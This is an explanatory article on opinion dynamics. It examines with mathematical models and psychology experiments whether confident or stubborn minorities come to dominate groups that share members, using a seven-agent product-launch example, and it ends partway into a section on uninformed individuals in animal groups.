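# Whether Confident Minorities Dominate Opinion in Multi-Agent Systems with Overlapping Subgroups

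## Background: confidence, overlapping groups and what it means to dominate

Opinion dynamics studies, largely through mathematical models, how opinions change when agents repeatedly influence one another. An agent is any participant that holds an opinion and can revise it, whether a person, a simulated person or a language model. A long-standing question in the field is whether a minority that is much surer of its view than everyone else will persuade the majority or adopt the majority's view. The answer depends partly on how the population divides into groups, since people mostly discuss things in families, teams and committees, and many belong to several such groups.

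In a simple example, seven agents, A to G, must decide whether to postpone a product launch. A, B, C and D meet in one group, and D, E, F and G meet in another. A is certain that the launch should wait, while the other six lean mildly towards going ahead. A never meets E, F or G, so A's view can reach them only through D, who attends both meetings. D is a shared member, and two groups overlap if they have at least one shared member.

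An opinion in such a case can be a choice between options (launch or postpone) or a position on a scale, such as from 0 for "launch" to 1 for "postpone". The difference matters because agents on a scale can settle on a position in between, while agents with two options can only switch or keep their choice.

The usual way to show who influences whom is a network of pairs. Each group of four becomes six links, for a total of twelve, and D has six links while everyone else has three. But the same network could also represent twelve private conversations, and hearing four colleagues disagree with you in one meeting is probably different from hearing four friends disagree on four separate evenings. *A new adaptive two-layer model for opinion spread in hypergraphs* (2025) includes this difference in its rules, which make an agent more likely to change its mind when all four other members of its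 group disagree with it than when four neighbours from four separate groups do.

A hypergraph is a network that keeps groups whole, because each of its links, called hyperedges, can join any number of agents. *Modeling the Impact of Group Interactions on Climate-related Opinion Change in Reddit* (2025) defines a hyperedge as a non-empty subset of the nodes. The seven agents form a hypergraph with two hyperedges, {A, B, C, D} and {D, E, F, G}. In *Optimality in group-driven social dynamics on hypergraphs*, Kim, Lee and Goh (2026) point out that hypergraphs have two structural features that ordinary networks lack, the size of each group and the extent of overlap between groups, and that there is still little theory about how either affects social dynamics.

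"Overlap" has a second technical meaning. *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions* (2025) measures how far small groups nest inside large ones, for example the fraction of all the trios contained in groups of four that also meet as trios. The two groups above contain eight trios. If A, B and C also had lunch as a trio, this overlap would be one eighth, though the number of agents who link the two groups would still be one.

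### What confidence can mean

A's certainty could show itself in several ways, and writers on the subject use "confidence" for all of them.

Expressed confidence is how sure an agent tells the others it is. An agent might say "I'm 95% certain", or just speak without hedging. Stubbornness is how strongly an agent holds to its earlier opinion when it hears others. Modellers often represent it by a number for each agent, as *Modeling the Impact of Group Interactions* does. The extreme case is a committed agent, which never changes its opinion. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), which deals with populations of language models, describes a committed agent by its behaviour, as one that never changes its speech in response to what it hears.

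Expressed confidence and stubbornness don't always occur together. A may announce 95% certainty and then change its mind at the first objection, while a juror may speak hesitantly through three days of deliberation without changing position. Expressed confidence affects the listeners, whereas stubbornness affects the agent who has it. If B, C and D move slightly towards A's opinion at every meeting and A doesn't move, the group drifts towards A even if A's manner never impressed anyone. So a model can show that a stubborn minority wins without showing whether sounding sure persuades anyone.

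None of this makes A right. An agent's calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right, and a badly calibrated agent can state its opinion forcefully and refuse to change it even when it is wrong.

### What it means to dominate

Suppose all seven agents in the example reach the same final opinion on the 0-to-1 scale. A's influence share is the weight of A's initial opinion in that final opinion. Equal influence would give each agent a share of about 14%, but the actual shares depend on how much weight the agents give one another and on D's membership in both groups. If A has a 40% share and starts at 1, while the others all start at 0.1, the final opinion is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. The launch still goes ahead, even though A has nearly three times an equal share.

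Conversion of the whole population is a much stronger outcome, in which all seven agents come to hold A's view. When committed agents do the converting, the critical mass is the smallest fraction of them that converts everyone else. Weaker versions are common in the literature. *A new adaptive two-layer model for opinion spread in hypergraphs* cites a model in which a sufficiently confident minority of 15% can win a majority for its opinion, though many agents may still disagree.

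Conversion is also far easier in a tiny group. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, an experiment with human participants, counts a trial as minority influence when fewer than half of the members impose their private answer on the whole group. In groups of three, this happened in 34.5% of trials, against 46.2% for majority influence. The 34.5% is weaker evidence for minority influence than it may seem, because a minority in a group of three is one person with only two others to win over. In groups of four, minorities and majorities each prevailed in just under 24% of trials, and in most of the rest, one half of an evenly split group prevailed.

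The weakest outcome that people call domination is survival, in which A still holds its view after the others have settled on theirs. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* reports a network experiment with people in which placing minority members close to one another kept their opinions more cohesive and slowed their drift towards the mainstream. The minority also pulled majority members some way in its direction. Survival can therefore be a step towards influence, but a view can also persist in part of a network indefinitely without ever prevailing. Both experiments concern single groups or networks, not groups that share members.

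### The argument for domination

The argument for expecting A to win, in the strong sense of converting everyone, is simple and intuitively appealing, and it rests on five assumptions.

1. Listeners give confident agents more weight. B, C and D count A's opinion for more than they count one another's.
2. The confident agent's group settles on its view. After some discussion B, C and D all favour postponing.
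3. Shared members carry the view to the next group with undiminished confidence. D walks into the other meeting as certain as A was, rather than as someone whom A talked round an hour ago.
4. The next group yields to a few voices. E, F and G outnumber D three to one and give way.
5. Agents count repeated messages as independent evidence. Once E starts to repeat D's view, F hears two people in favour and treats them as two separate judgements, although both trace back to A.

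The first four assumptions have to hold in sequence. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, A would convert both groups only about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). In a longer row of groups, the third and fourth assumptions have to hold again each time the view passes to a new group. With the same invented odds, a view that had already won its first group would get through nine more less than 2% of the time. Real populations have many routes between groups, so this arithmetic makes the argument look weaker than it is. Repetition may also help the view spread, because a group that treats repeated opinions as new evidence is easier to convince. But D also hears three hesitant colleagues in the second meeting and may bring their doubts back to the first.

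The sections below test these links against models and experiments, and note whether the groups in each one overlapped. Psychologists were already studying some of these links in the 1950s.

### Asch, Moscovici and Latané

Solomon Asch studied what happens to a lone dissenter. He put one student in a room with six to eight others and had each person say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. By secret agreement, the others all named the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 trials. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that 123 students went along with the group in 36.8% of these judgements, although people who judge the lines alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's full account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), reports that 24% of the students never yielded and 27% yielded on eight or more of the 12 trials. Many of those who held out had what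 Asch called "staunch confidence in their own judgment".

Two of Asch's variations bear on D's position in the second meeting. In the first, students gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. D, alone against E, F and G, would face nearly the full pressure of a majority. In the second, one other person gave the correct answer, and errors fell to a quarter of their previous level. A second shared member might therefore have much more effect than one would expect from doubling the number of shared members. But when the partner joined the majority after six trials, the subjects yielded about as often from then on as if they had never had a partner.

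Asch's basic finding has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 participants and five confederates (people who secretly work for the experimenter) in each group. They found errors in 33% of the judgements, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money, and a conformity rate of 38% on political opinions. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) criticises psychologists for usually presenting Asch's work as proof that people conform, when roughly 68% of the responses were independent. The figure for Asch's 123 students is nearer 63%, but the criticism still holds. A more basic limit on what the experiment can show about minorities is that Asch's majorities followed a script, so his subjects could resist them but could not persuade them.

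Serge Moscovici, a psychologist in Paris, reversed the design by putting the confederates in the minority. In 1969 he, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed blue slides to groups of four real participants and two confederates who called the slides green. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reports that when the confederates said "green" every time, the participants did so in 8.42% of their answers, against 0.25% in a control condition without confederates. When the confederates said "green" on only two thirds of the slides, the figure was 1.25%. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* reports that the participants were all women, that they saw 36 slides, and that 32% of them answered "green" at least once.

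So consistency mattered, but the effect was small. A third of each group was fully committed, yet more than nine in ten of the participants' answers stayed blue. In a 1976 follow-up by Moscovici and Lage, a consistent minority of two drew 10.07% green answers from four participants, while a consistent majority of four drew 40.16% from two.

Moscovici thought the more interesting change was private. After the 1969 sessions, the participants sorted coloured disks on their own, and those who had faced the consistent minority used "green" for disks that people usually see as closer to blue. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, report that this was more likely among participants who had never said "green" in front of the group. They concede that the participants may have adopted the minority's word without any change in what they saw.

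In their explanation, a minority that never wavers appears committed and confident, and the majority eventually starts to consider whether it might have a point. The confederates were following instructions and weren't actually confident, but their commitment made them seem so. Firmness doesn't always give this impression, since people may also see it as rigidity. In experiments that Butera and colleagues describe, minorities who declared themselves "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position generally won less open agreement than minorities who were "rather" in favour on some points.

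Bibb Latané saw no need for separate theories of majorities and minorities. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, treat the impact of any set of people on a listener as a product of their strength (status, power, ability), their immediacy (closeness in space or time) and their number. Each additional person adds less than the one before:

I = s × N^t, with t below 1

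Here I is the impact, N the number of people, s the impact of a single person in that situation and t the rate at which extra people count. In one field study, 1,008 students at Ohio State University signed "yes" or "no" on questionnaires that already had up to twelve signatures on one side. The best-fitting curve was 24 × N^0.38. On that curve, one signature sways 24% of those who would otherwise have disagreed, and twelve sway about 62%, roughly two and a half times as many.

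Diminishing returns to group size help minorities. Suppose that t is one half and that E, still undecided, hears D on one side and F and G on the other. F and G together have 1.41 times the impact of one of them, so D needs to be only a little over 1.4 times as strong as either to tip E. It is a further assumption that sounding sure counts as strength, since Latané and Wolf's own examples are status, power and ability. A is not in the room, so lower immediacy reduces A's impact. Moscovici held that a lone dissenter could gain from being alone, because a single person is more consistent than a faction, but Latané and Wolf expect every extra member to help, though by less each time. All the work on both sides concerns people facing a single group or a single set of opinions, without shared members.

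### How language model agents exchange opinions

A language model agent is a large language model that has a role and a memory and replies to messages from other agents. Agents commonly interact through multi-agent debate, which *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) describes as several instances of a model exchanging and revising their answers over multiple rounds. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits the format to Du and colleagues, who found that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Typically, each agent first answers the question alone. A program then copies the other agents' answers, often with their reasons, into each agent's next prompt and asks for a new answer. After a few rounds, the program takes the final answer from a vote or the consensus.

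The agents exchange only text, so they express confidence as a phrase or a percentage in a message. An agent's stubbornness depends on the model's training and instructions rather than on a setting that controls it directly, but an experimenter who wants a committed agent can replace its replies with a fixed script. To make two groups overlap, the program gives one agent the messages of both. That agent passes on only what it writes in its next message, so if D reports A's view as "some people think we should wait", the second group never learns how sure A was. If three agents send E an argument they all got from one source, E sees three messages and can't tell that they share a source unless someone says so.

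## Weighted averaging: how confidence and shared membership combine

In the simplest mathematical model of the launch discussion, every agent moves after each round to a weighted average of the positions it has heard on the 0-to-1 scale, possibly including its own. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) traces the idea to the social psychologist John French, who wanted to measure social power, and to Morris DeGroot, who wanted a way for experts to agree on a probability. The model represents both kinds of confidence. Stubbornness is the weight that A gives its own opinion, and expressed confidence can raise the weight that others give A.

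### The DeGroot model

In each round, agent i replaces its opinion with

x_i(k+1) = w_i1 x_1(k) + w_i2 x_2(k) + … + w_in x_n(k)

Here x_i(k) is agent i's opinion after k rounds and w_ij is the weight that agent i gives agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

Suppose the seven agents ignore their own opinions and weigh everyone they meet equally, with A starting at 1 and the others at 0.1. In the first round, A drops to 0.1, the average of B, C and D. B and C rise to 0.4, because one of the three people they hear is A. D hears six people and rises only to 0.25. E, F and G stay at 0.1, since nobody they listen to has heard A yet. In the second round, they hear D at 0.25 and move to 0.15. A's certainty is therefore much weaker by the time it reaches the second meeting, contrary to the assumption that shared members pass on a view at full strength.

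Repeated averaging usually ends in consensus. It always does if every agent gives some weight to its own opinion and at least one agent's opinion can reach everybody, directly or through others. This self-weight prevents opinions from oscillating forever, as they can when two agents keep adopting each other's opinion. The seven agents would converge even without self-weight, because their groups have more than two members.

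The value they converge to is a weighted average of the initial opinions:

final opinion = π_1 x_1(0) + π_2 x_2(0) + … + π_n x_n(0)

The weights π_i form the stationary vector, and each one is that agent's influence share. They satisfy

π_j = π_1 w_1j + π_2 w_2j + … + π_n w_nj

so an agent has influence to the extent that influential agents give it weight. When links run both ways and agents weigh all their contacts equally, the solution is very simple. As Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, point out, each agent's influence is its number of links divided by the sum of everyone's links. D has 6 of 24 and the others have 3 each, which gives D an influence of 1/4 and everyone else 1/8. The final opinion in the example is 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 0.1, or about 0.21, and the launch goes ahead.

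### Adding self-weight

Now let agent i keep weight c_i on its own current opinion and divide the remaining 1 − c_i among its contacts in the same proportions as before. Its influence becomes proportional to

π_i / (1 − c_i)

where π_i is its influence without self-weight. Jia, MirTabatabaei and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, prove this for any network in which every agent can reach every other, so it covers overlapping groups. The argument is short. If p_i is the new influence, the stationary equation makes p_j equal to c_j p_j plus the sum of p_i (1 − c_i) w_ij over the other agents. Moving c_j p_j to the left side shows that the quantities p_i (1 − c_i) obey the same equation as the original π_i, so they must be proportional to them.

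In each round, an agent with a self-weight of 0.8 gives others' opinions a fifth of the weight that an agent with no self-weight gives them, so its π_i is multiplied by five. If D is the only such agent, its value rises from 0.25 to 1.25 while the other six agents' values still add up to 0.75, which gives D 62.5% of the total. The table gives the same calculation for A and for a member of one undivided group of seven.

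| The one confident agent | Influence with no self-weight | Influence with self-weight 0.8 | Final opinion at self-weight 0.8, if this agent starts at 1 and the others at 0.1 | Self-weight needed for half the influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member, such as A | 12.5% | 41.7% | 0.475 | 0.86 |
| Shared member D | 25% | 62.5% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Anyone in one group of seven | 14.3% | 45.5% | 0.51 | 0.83 |

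With these numbers, A loses the decision when the seven people are divided into two meetings, because the result moves from 0.475, on the launch side of the midpoint, to 0.51, just over the other side. That reversal depends on the invented starting opinions, but the much larger gap between A and D does not.

An agent's self-weight affects the final result only relative to the other agents' self-weights. If all seven agents had a self-weight of 0.8, the factor of five would cancel and A would be back at 12.5%, though the group would take longer to agree. If the other six had a self-weight of 0.5, A's 0.8 would give it 26.3%.

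The outcome also depends on when the discussion stops. If A's self-weight is 0.8 and everyone else's is zero, B and C pass the midpoint in the third round and are still at 0.51 after five, while D is at 0.40 and E, F and G are at 0.30. If the first group voted then, it would vote to postpone. With more rounds, the second group's doubts reach B and C through D and lower them to 0.475.

### Getting more weight from others

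A's manner might instead lead B, C and D to give A twice the weight they give anyone else they meet. A's influence then rises from 12.5% to 20%. If they give A m times the usual weight, A's influence is m/(2m + 6), which approaches 50% as m grows but never reaches it.

Jia and colleagues prove that this ceiling is general. In any network of at least three agents without self-weight, where everyone can reach everyone, nobody's influence exceeds one half. An agent with no self-weight takes its whole opinion from others in each round, so its influence can't be greater than theirs combined. Self-weight removes this limit, and as c_i approaches 1, the agent's influence approaches 100%. In this model, an agent can therefore gain at most half of the influence by being persuasive if it keeps no weight on itself, but nearly all of it by being stubborn, even if others give it no extra weight. The two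 advantages also add to each other. With double weight from its listeners and a self-weight of 0.8, A would have 55.6% of the influence.

### Confidence that depends on past influence

So far A's self-weight has been fixed. But groups that meet regularly discuss one issue after another, and members may notice how much they influenced the last decision. Jia and colleagues model this by setting each agent's self-weight on the next issue equal to its influence on the previous one. They cite earlier findings by co-author Noah Friedkin that the self-weights people reported rose and fell with their control over previous outcomes.

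If A starts with a self-weight of 0.8 and the others with none, A's influence on successive issues is 41.7%, 17.9%, 12.8% and 11.9%, and it settles at 11.8%. D's influence rises from 16.7% on the first issue to 29.4%, a lasting advantage that comes from its shared membership. These final values depend only on the network, so they would be the same if D or E had started as the confident agent. *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proves that the effect of agents' initial self-weights decays exponentially, even if the network changes between issues.

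The result assumes that agents judge their own influence correctly. Jia and colleagues think this reasonable in groups of up to about a hundred, where people can see who shaped a decision. But someone as certain as A may be especially likely to misjudge their influence, and an agent who never lowers its self-weight doesn't lose influence in this way.

### Agents who stay anchored to their first opinion

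Self-weight attaches an agent to its current opinion, which may already have moved a long way. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents also remain attached to the opinion they started with:

x_i(k+1) = γ_i x_i(0) + (1 − γ_i) × (agent i's weighted average of current opinions)

The anchor γ_i runs from 0, which gives the DeGroot model, to 1, which gives a committed agent. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) fits the model to debates between language models and gives each agent a separate self-weight, which reinforces the anchor. An agent with an anchor of 0.1 and a self-weight of 0.8 ends up with the same opinion as it would with an anchor of about 0.36 and no self-weight.

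Anchored agents generally don't reach consensus, so influence has to mean something slightly different, namely an agent's share of the group's mean final opinion. In a single group where everyone averages all the members, including themselves, this share is easy to find. Call the mean final opinion M. Agent i ends at γ_i x_i(0) + (1 − γ_i) M. Averaging this over all agents and solving for M gives

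M = (γ_1 x_1(0) + … + γ_n x_n(0)) / (γ_1 + … + γ_n)

and agent i's share is γ_i/Σγ, its anchor divided by the sum of all the anchors. With an anchor of 0.8 against six agents at 0.1 each, A has 0.8/1.4, or 57%.

If A is the only anchored agent, its share is γ_A/γ_A, or 100%, even when γ_A is 0.01. The other agents aren't anchored to their initial opinions, so averaging gradually removes the influence of those opinions, while A mixes a little of its own initial opinion back in every round. The group can settle only when everyone holds A's initial opinion, because at any other shared opinion A would still move back toward its initial one. The *Tutorial* proves a more general result, which implies that the same happens in overlapping groups as long as A's opinion can reach everyone through some chain of listeners.

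This is the purest case of domination by a confident minority, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it can take more rounds than most discussions last. In a group of seven, an anchor of 0.01 closes only 1/700 of the remaining distance between the mean and A's opinion in each round, so it takes about 485 rounds to close half the distance. An anchor of 0.8 takes about six.

Second, A wins completely only if no other agent has an anchor. If one other agent also has an anchor of 0.01, A's share falls from 100% to 50%, and if all seven agents do, it falls to 14.3%. Strengthening A's anchor has a limited effect. Against six agents with anchors of 0.2, A gets 40% with an anchor of 0.8 and only 45% as a fully committed agent. Most people probably hold on to their first opinion at least slightly, so the model gives little reason to expect a lone stubborn agent to convert everyone.

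The *Tutorial* illustrates the difference with four agents, one of whom is committed to an opinion of 0.6 while the others start at −1, −0.2 and 1. Without anchors, all four end at 0.6. When the other three have anchors of 0.2 to 0.3, they move towards the committed agent but still disagree, and solving the equations gives final opinions of about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

When groups overlap, such splits follow the group boundaries. Suppose again that A has an anchor of 0.8 and the other six have anchors of 0.1, and that everyone averages the opinions of the people they meet. B and C end at 0.63, D at 0.53, and E, F and G at 0.42. The rest of A's group, including the shared member D, now favours postponing, but E, F and G still prefer to launch. In one undivided group of seven with the same anchors, all six would end at 0.59 and favour postponing.

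Anchors also reduce the advantage of shared membership. If all seven agents have the same very weak anchor, D's share is close to the DeGroot value of 25%. With anchors of 0.5 it is 20.4%, and it approaches 14.3% as the anchors approach 1, because strongly anchored agents give little weight to anyone else's opinion, including D's.

Groups can also remain split without anchors if members see only one another's choices. In *Continuous opinions and discrete actions in social networks*, Chowdhury, Morărescu and colleagues (2016) study agents whose opinions change more slowly the closer they are to 0 or 1. These agents reach consensus when they see one another's exact opinions. But if they see only which side of the midpoint the others are on, a set of agents who start on the same side stays there permanently, provided each has at least as many contacts inside the set as outside it. If A, B, C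 and D all favour postponing and E, F and G all favour launching, both sets meet this condition. D, with three contacts on each side, drifts towards the midpoint but never crosses it.

### Why the groups reduce to pairs

The calculations above used the network of pairs, although the seven agents meet in two groups. This does not change the results for averaging models. Neuhäuser, Lambiotte and Schaub (2021), in *Consensus Dynamics and Opinion Formation on Hypergraphs*, show that a network of pairs can exactly reproduce a group's influence whenever that influence is linear.

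In a trio of agents i, j and k, the linear pull on agent i is (x_j − x_i) + (x_k − x_i). Each term involves only one other agent, so the trio affects i exactly as two separate conversations would. Summing the pulls over all groups gives each pair of agents a link whose weight is the number of groups they share. In these models, two meetings of four agents therefore have the same effect as twelve private conversations. A group has an effect beyond that of its pairs only if its influence is nonlinear, for example if two members who agree exert a stronger pull together than the sum of their separate pulls.

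In the DeGroot version, the reduction implies that an agent's influence without self-weight is its share of all the seats, provided that all groups are the same size and agents weight each contact by the number of groups they share. Two groups of four have eight seats. D fills two of them and A fills one, which gives 1/4 and 1/8 again. If the groups shared two members, C and D, each would have 1/4 and A would still have 1/8. The second shared member would not strengthen A's view as it passed to the other group, whereas in Asch's experiments a second dissenter made a large difference.

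Belonging to two groups gives D more influence only if it doesn't also make D correspondingly easier to sway. The DeGroot model meets this condition because D divides a fixed amount of attention among six people instead of three. In the linear version that Neuhäuser and colleagues use, each contact pulls equally hard however many there are, so D has twice as many listeners but is also twice as easy to move. The two effects cancel, and the final opinion is the plain average of the initial ones, with a weight of 1/7 for each agent. The self-weight formula gives the same answer. If every agent gives each contact a weight of 0.1, D keeps 0.4 on itself and the others keep 0.7. D's influence is then proportional to 0.25/0.6 and A's to 0.125/0.3, which are equal.

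### Confident agents in large populations

Golub and Jackson study a growing population in which each agent starts with an independent estimate of a true value. The estimates contain errors but are right on average, and the agents then average them as in the DeGroot model. Golub and Jackson prove that the final consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero as the population grows. Otherwise, that agent's error never averages out. When agents weigh all their contacts equally, the condition is that the best-connected agent's share of all links in the network shrinks to zero.

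Whether this condition holds can depend on how the groups overlap. Take 100 groups of four, with 301 agents in total. If the groups form a chain, in which each shares one member with the next, each shared member fills two of the 400 seats and has 0.5% of the influence. If D instead sits in all 100 groups and nobody else sits in more than one, D fills 100 seats and has 25% of the influence. That is the same share as with two groups, and it doesn't shrink however many groups are added this way.

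Confidence is a weak substitute for belonging to every group. An ordinary member of the chain with a self-weight of 0.8 has about 1.2% of the total influence, while D, sitting in every group with the same self-weight, would have 62.5%. The ordinary member would need a self-weight of about 0.9975 to have half.

Two of Golub and Jackson's examples show that dominant agents may be hard to spot. In one, a central agent gives 1% of its weight to everyone else combined, and each of the others gives 1% to the centre and the rest to itself. The centre has half of the influence whether there are ten agents or a million, because its influence depends on how much attention it receives relative to how much it gives. In the other, the agents stand in a line and each gives 90% of its weight to the one before it, while the first agent gives 90% to itself. In a long line, the first agent has about 89% of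 the influence, although only one other agent listens to it directly.

These agents also average in an opinion as if it were new each time it comes back to them through another person, which was the fifth assumption in the argument for domination. Yet Golub and Jackson show that very large populations of such agents can still reach the truth. Double counting alone doesn't let a confident few determine the outcome, provided that attention is spread widely enough.

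A large population slows the influence of an agent who is the only one with an anchor, but doesn't prevent it from prevailing in the long run, because the agent's share is 100% however many others there are. In one undivided group of 301, an agent with an anchor of 0.01 would need about 21,000 rounds to move the mean halfway to its opinion.

Golub and Jackson also assume that everyone starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this assumption and finds that networks that would otherwise combine everyone's information may reflect only a fraction of it. Roughly, each initial opinion gets the combined link share of all the agents it reaches before any other opinion does. If only A and E had a view about the launch and the other five were undecided, A and E would each have half the influence, compared with an eighth each when all seven start with a view.

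## How people weigh one confident opinion against many hesitant ones

The averaging models show what happens if listeners give a confident person extra weight, but the launch example used invented weights. In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) measured how much people change their answers when they learn one other person's answer and how sure that person is.

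### How 59 people revised their answers

In the first of two experiments, 52 people answered 32 general knowledge questions alone, such as the length of the river Oder in kilometres, and rated their confidence from 1 (very unsure) to 6 (very sure). In the second, another 59 people answered 15 of these questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer and confidence rating of a randomly chosen person from the first experiment and could then revise their own. This gave 885 revisions.

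Participants kept their answer in 53% of cases, compromised in 43% and adopted the other person's answer in only 4%. When they compromised, they moved an average of 40% of the way toward the other person's answer. Across all cases, they moved about a fifth of the way on average (0.43 × 0.4 + 0.04 ≈ 0.21), which implies a self-weight of about 0.79, close to the 0.8 that A had in the averaging examples. But this is the average for everyone, so it gives A no advantage over the other six.

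Participants' responses depended on the difference in confidence and the distance between the two answers. Moussaïd and colleagues measure distance as a fraction of a person's own answer, so someone who said 400 and hears 700 is at a distance of 0.75. They then make the most common response in each situation a fixed rule.

| Distance of the other answer | Keep own answer | Compromise | Adopt the other answer | Change in own confidence |
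|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near (below 0.3) | Always | Never | Never | If the other person is at least as sure, an even chance of rising one point (a certainty if the gap is 4 or more) |
| Intermediate (0.3 to 1.1) | If at least as sure as the other person | If the other person is 1 or 2 points surer | If the other person is 3 or more points surer | If the other person is 3 or more points surer, an even chance of rising one point |
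| Far (above 1.1) | If the other person is at most 2 points surer | If the other person is 3 or more points surer | Never | Falls one point if the other person is 4 or more points less sure |

So agreement makes people more confident without changing their answers. Participants who started with a confidence of 5 or 6 lowered it almost 70% of the time after seeing an answer far from their own. This supports the last entry, which seems surprising because very confident people lose confidence even when the distant answer comes from someone very unsure.

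Suppose the seven members of the launch team are estimating first-week orders. A says 700 with a confidence of 6, and the others all say 400 with a confidence of 2. Under the rule, D adopts 700 after talking with A and has an even chance of rising to a confidence of 3. When D then meets E, E keeps 400 if D is still at 2 but compromises on 520 if D is at 3. D would need a confidence of 5 for E to adopt 700.

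As in the averaging model, A's view is weaker by the time it reaches the second meeting, but for a different reason. D adopts A's answer at once but becomes as certain as A only slowly, if at all. Meanwhile, E, F and G all answer 400, and their agreement makes them surer of it. If E's confidence reaches 4 while D's is still 3, D is the one who compromises.

The example goes beyond the experiment, in which each person responded to only one other person and there were no groups. The evidence for outright adoption is also thin. Only about 35 of the 885 revisions were adoptions, yet under the rule a person always adopts the other's answer when it is at an intermediate distance from their own and the other person is at least three points more confident.

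### A simulated contest between experts and a majority

Moussaïd and colleagues then had simulated agents follow the rule for 300 rounds. In each round, the agents met in random pairs and both revised their answers. When the agents started with the answers and confidence ratings of the 52 real participants, most ended up near a single answer. This answer correlated moderately with the median of the initial answers (0.46), but hardly at all with their mean (−0.05) or with the truth (0.11).

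At first, unsure agents changed their answers a lot without becoming more confident. Once enough of them had gathered around one answer, they began to confirm one another, grew more confident and drew others to that answer. This could start with a cluster of hesitant agents who had similar answers, which Moussaïd and colleagues call the majority effect, or with one or a few very confident agents, which they call the expert effect.

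To find out which effect is stronger, they gave a minority of "experts" one answer and a confidence of 6, and gave everyone else another answer and a confidence of 1 to 3. The experts were defined only by their confidence, not by having the right answer. When they made up less than about 10% of the population, the majority's answer prevailed, and when they made up more than 20%, theirs did. The tipping point was near 15%. Between 10% and 20%, the population generally settled somewhere between the two answers, though in rare cases it split.

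These experts are nearly committed agents. No partner can be more confident than an agent at confidence 6, so under the rule the agent can't change its answer until its confidence drops. That happens only when a very unsure partner gives an answer more than 2.1 times as large as the agent's own. If the experts hold the higher of the two answers, their confidence never drops, and the majority can win only if its members become too confident to change their own answer.

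Majority members therefore need to gain enough confidence before they meet an expert. If the answers are at an intermediate distance, a majority member who starts at a confidence of 2 must gain four points before experts have no effect. That takes an average of about eight conversations with partners who agree, even if every partner is at least as sure. The chance of meeting no experts in eight rounds is 43% with 10% experts (0.9 to the eighth power) and 17% with 20%. This rough calculation gives some idea of why the tipping point lies where it does.

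Moussaïd and colleagues also added neutral agents with random answers and low confidence. These agents hardly changed the tipping point until they made up more than 70% of the population. Above that share, noise gradually overwhelmed both effects.

The 15% figure has some independent support, because a quite different model, with agents who never yield, gave a similar threshold. But random pairing favors the experts. Each expert could meet anyone directly, without a D to pass the message on, and their listeners, unlike Asch's subjects, never faced a whole group that disagreed.

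### Does the rule hold up?

The simulation assumes that a rule taken from a single exchange still holds when applied 300 times, and Moussaïd and colleagues wanted this assumption checked. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) provide a partial check in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*. In their study, 861 people in separate groups of six estimated the proportions of colours or the number of objects in pictures over three rounds. From the second round on, participants saw the other members' previous estimates, but no confidence ratings.

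In the colour task, people moved less the second time. The median distance between a participant's estimate and the group's mean fell from 5.5 to 4.2 and then to 3.5 percentage points. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues suggest that groups may never reach consensus if the movement keeps slowing like this. This doesn't refute the fixed rule, which also makes agents harder to move as their confidence grows. But if real people stop responding sooner than the simulated ones, a minority's view may not have time to spread.

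A closer variant of the original experiment is a bigger problem for the rule. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, asked 85 Argentine students the same 20 questions twice. The second time, the students also saw an answer that supposedly came from an earlier participant or from the average of a group. The experimenters had made up these answers, always within 20% of the truth, and had added a random confidence score from 0 to 5 to those attributed to an individual.

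The confidence gap again strongly affected whether people changed their answers. On the curves Chacoma and Zanette fitted to their data, students who were five points less sure than the other person adopted that person's answer 62% of the time and kept their own 10% of the time. At equal confidence, they adopted it 8% of the time and kept their own 68% of the time. Confident people are also harder to influence on questions with no right answer. *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025) reports that the surer participants were of what they saw in an inkblot, the less likely they were to switch to an interpretation that online comments promoted.

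But the distance between the answers made hardly any difference to the Argentine students, and their three responses overlapped so much that Chacoma and Zanette saw no basis for dividing the situations into zones. This weakens the case for a tipping point at 15%, which comes from a rule with sharp boundaries. In Chacoma and Zanette's own simulations, agents instead choose each response with some probability. Ordinary agents converge on roughly the average initial opinion, but if a single leader has a fixed opinion, everyone eventually adopts it, much as they do with a lone anchored agent in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. One run had a single leader among 10,000 agents, although the others heard the leader 100 times as often as they heard anyone else.

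The same experiment allows a rare direct comparison between the influence of an individual and that of a group. Students adopted the individual's answer in 14% of cases and the group's in 9%, but they compromised with the individual in 25% of cases and with the group in 38%. Students therefore changed their answers more often in response to the group, though the average shift was roughly 30% of the way toward the other answer in both conditions. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either, since the individual was often unsure and the group's average came without a confidence score.

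### When uninformed individuals help the majority

Neutral agents made Moussaïd's crowd less predictable without favouring either side. Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011) found something different using theory and experiments with fish in *Uninformed individuals promote democratic consensus in animal groups*. A strongly opinionated minority can dictate a group's choice under a wide range of conditions, but control returns to the numerical majority when uninformed individuals are present.

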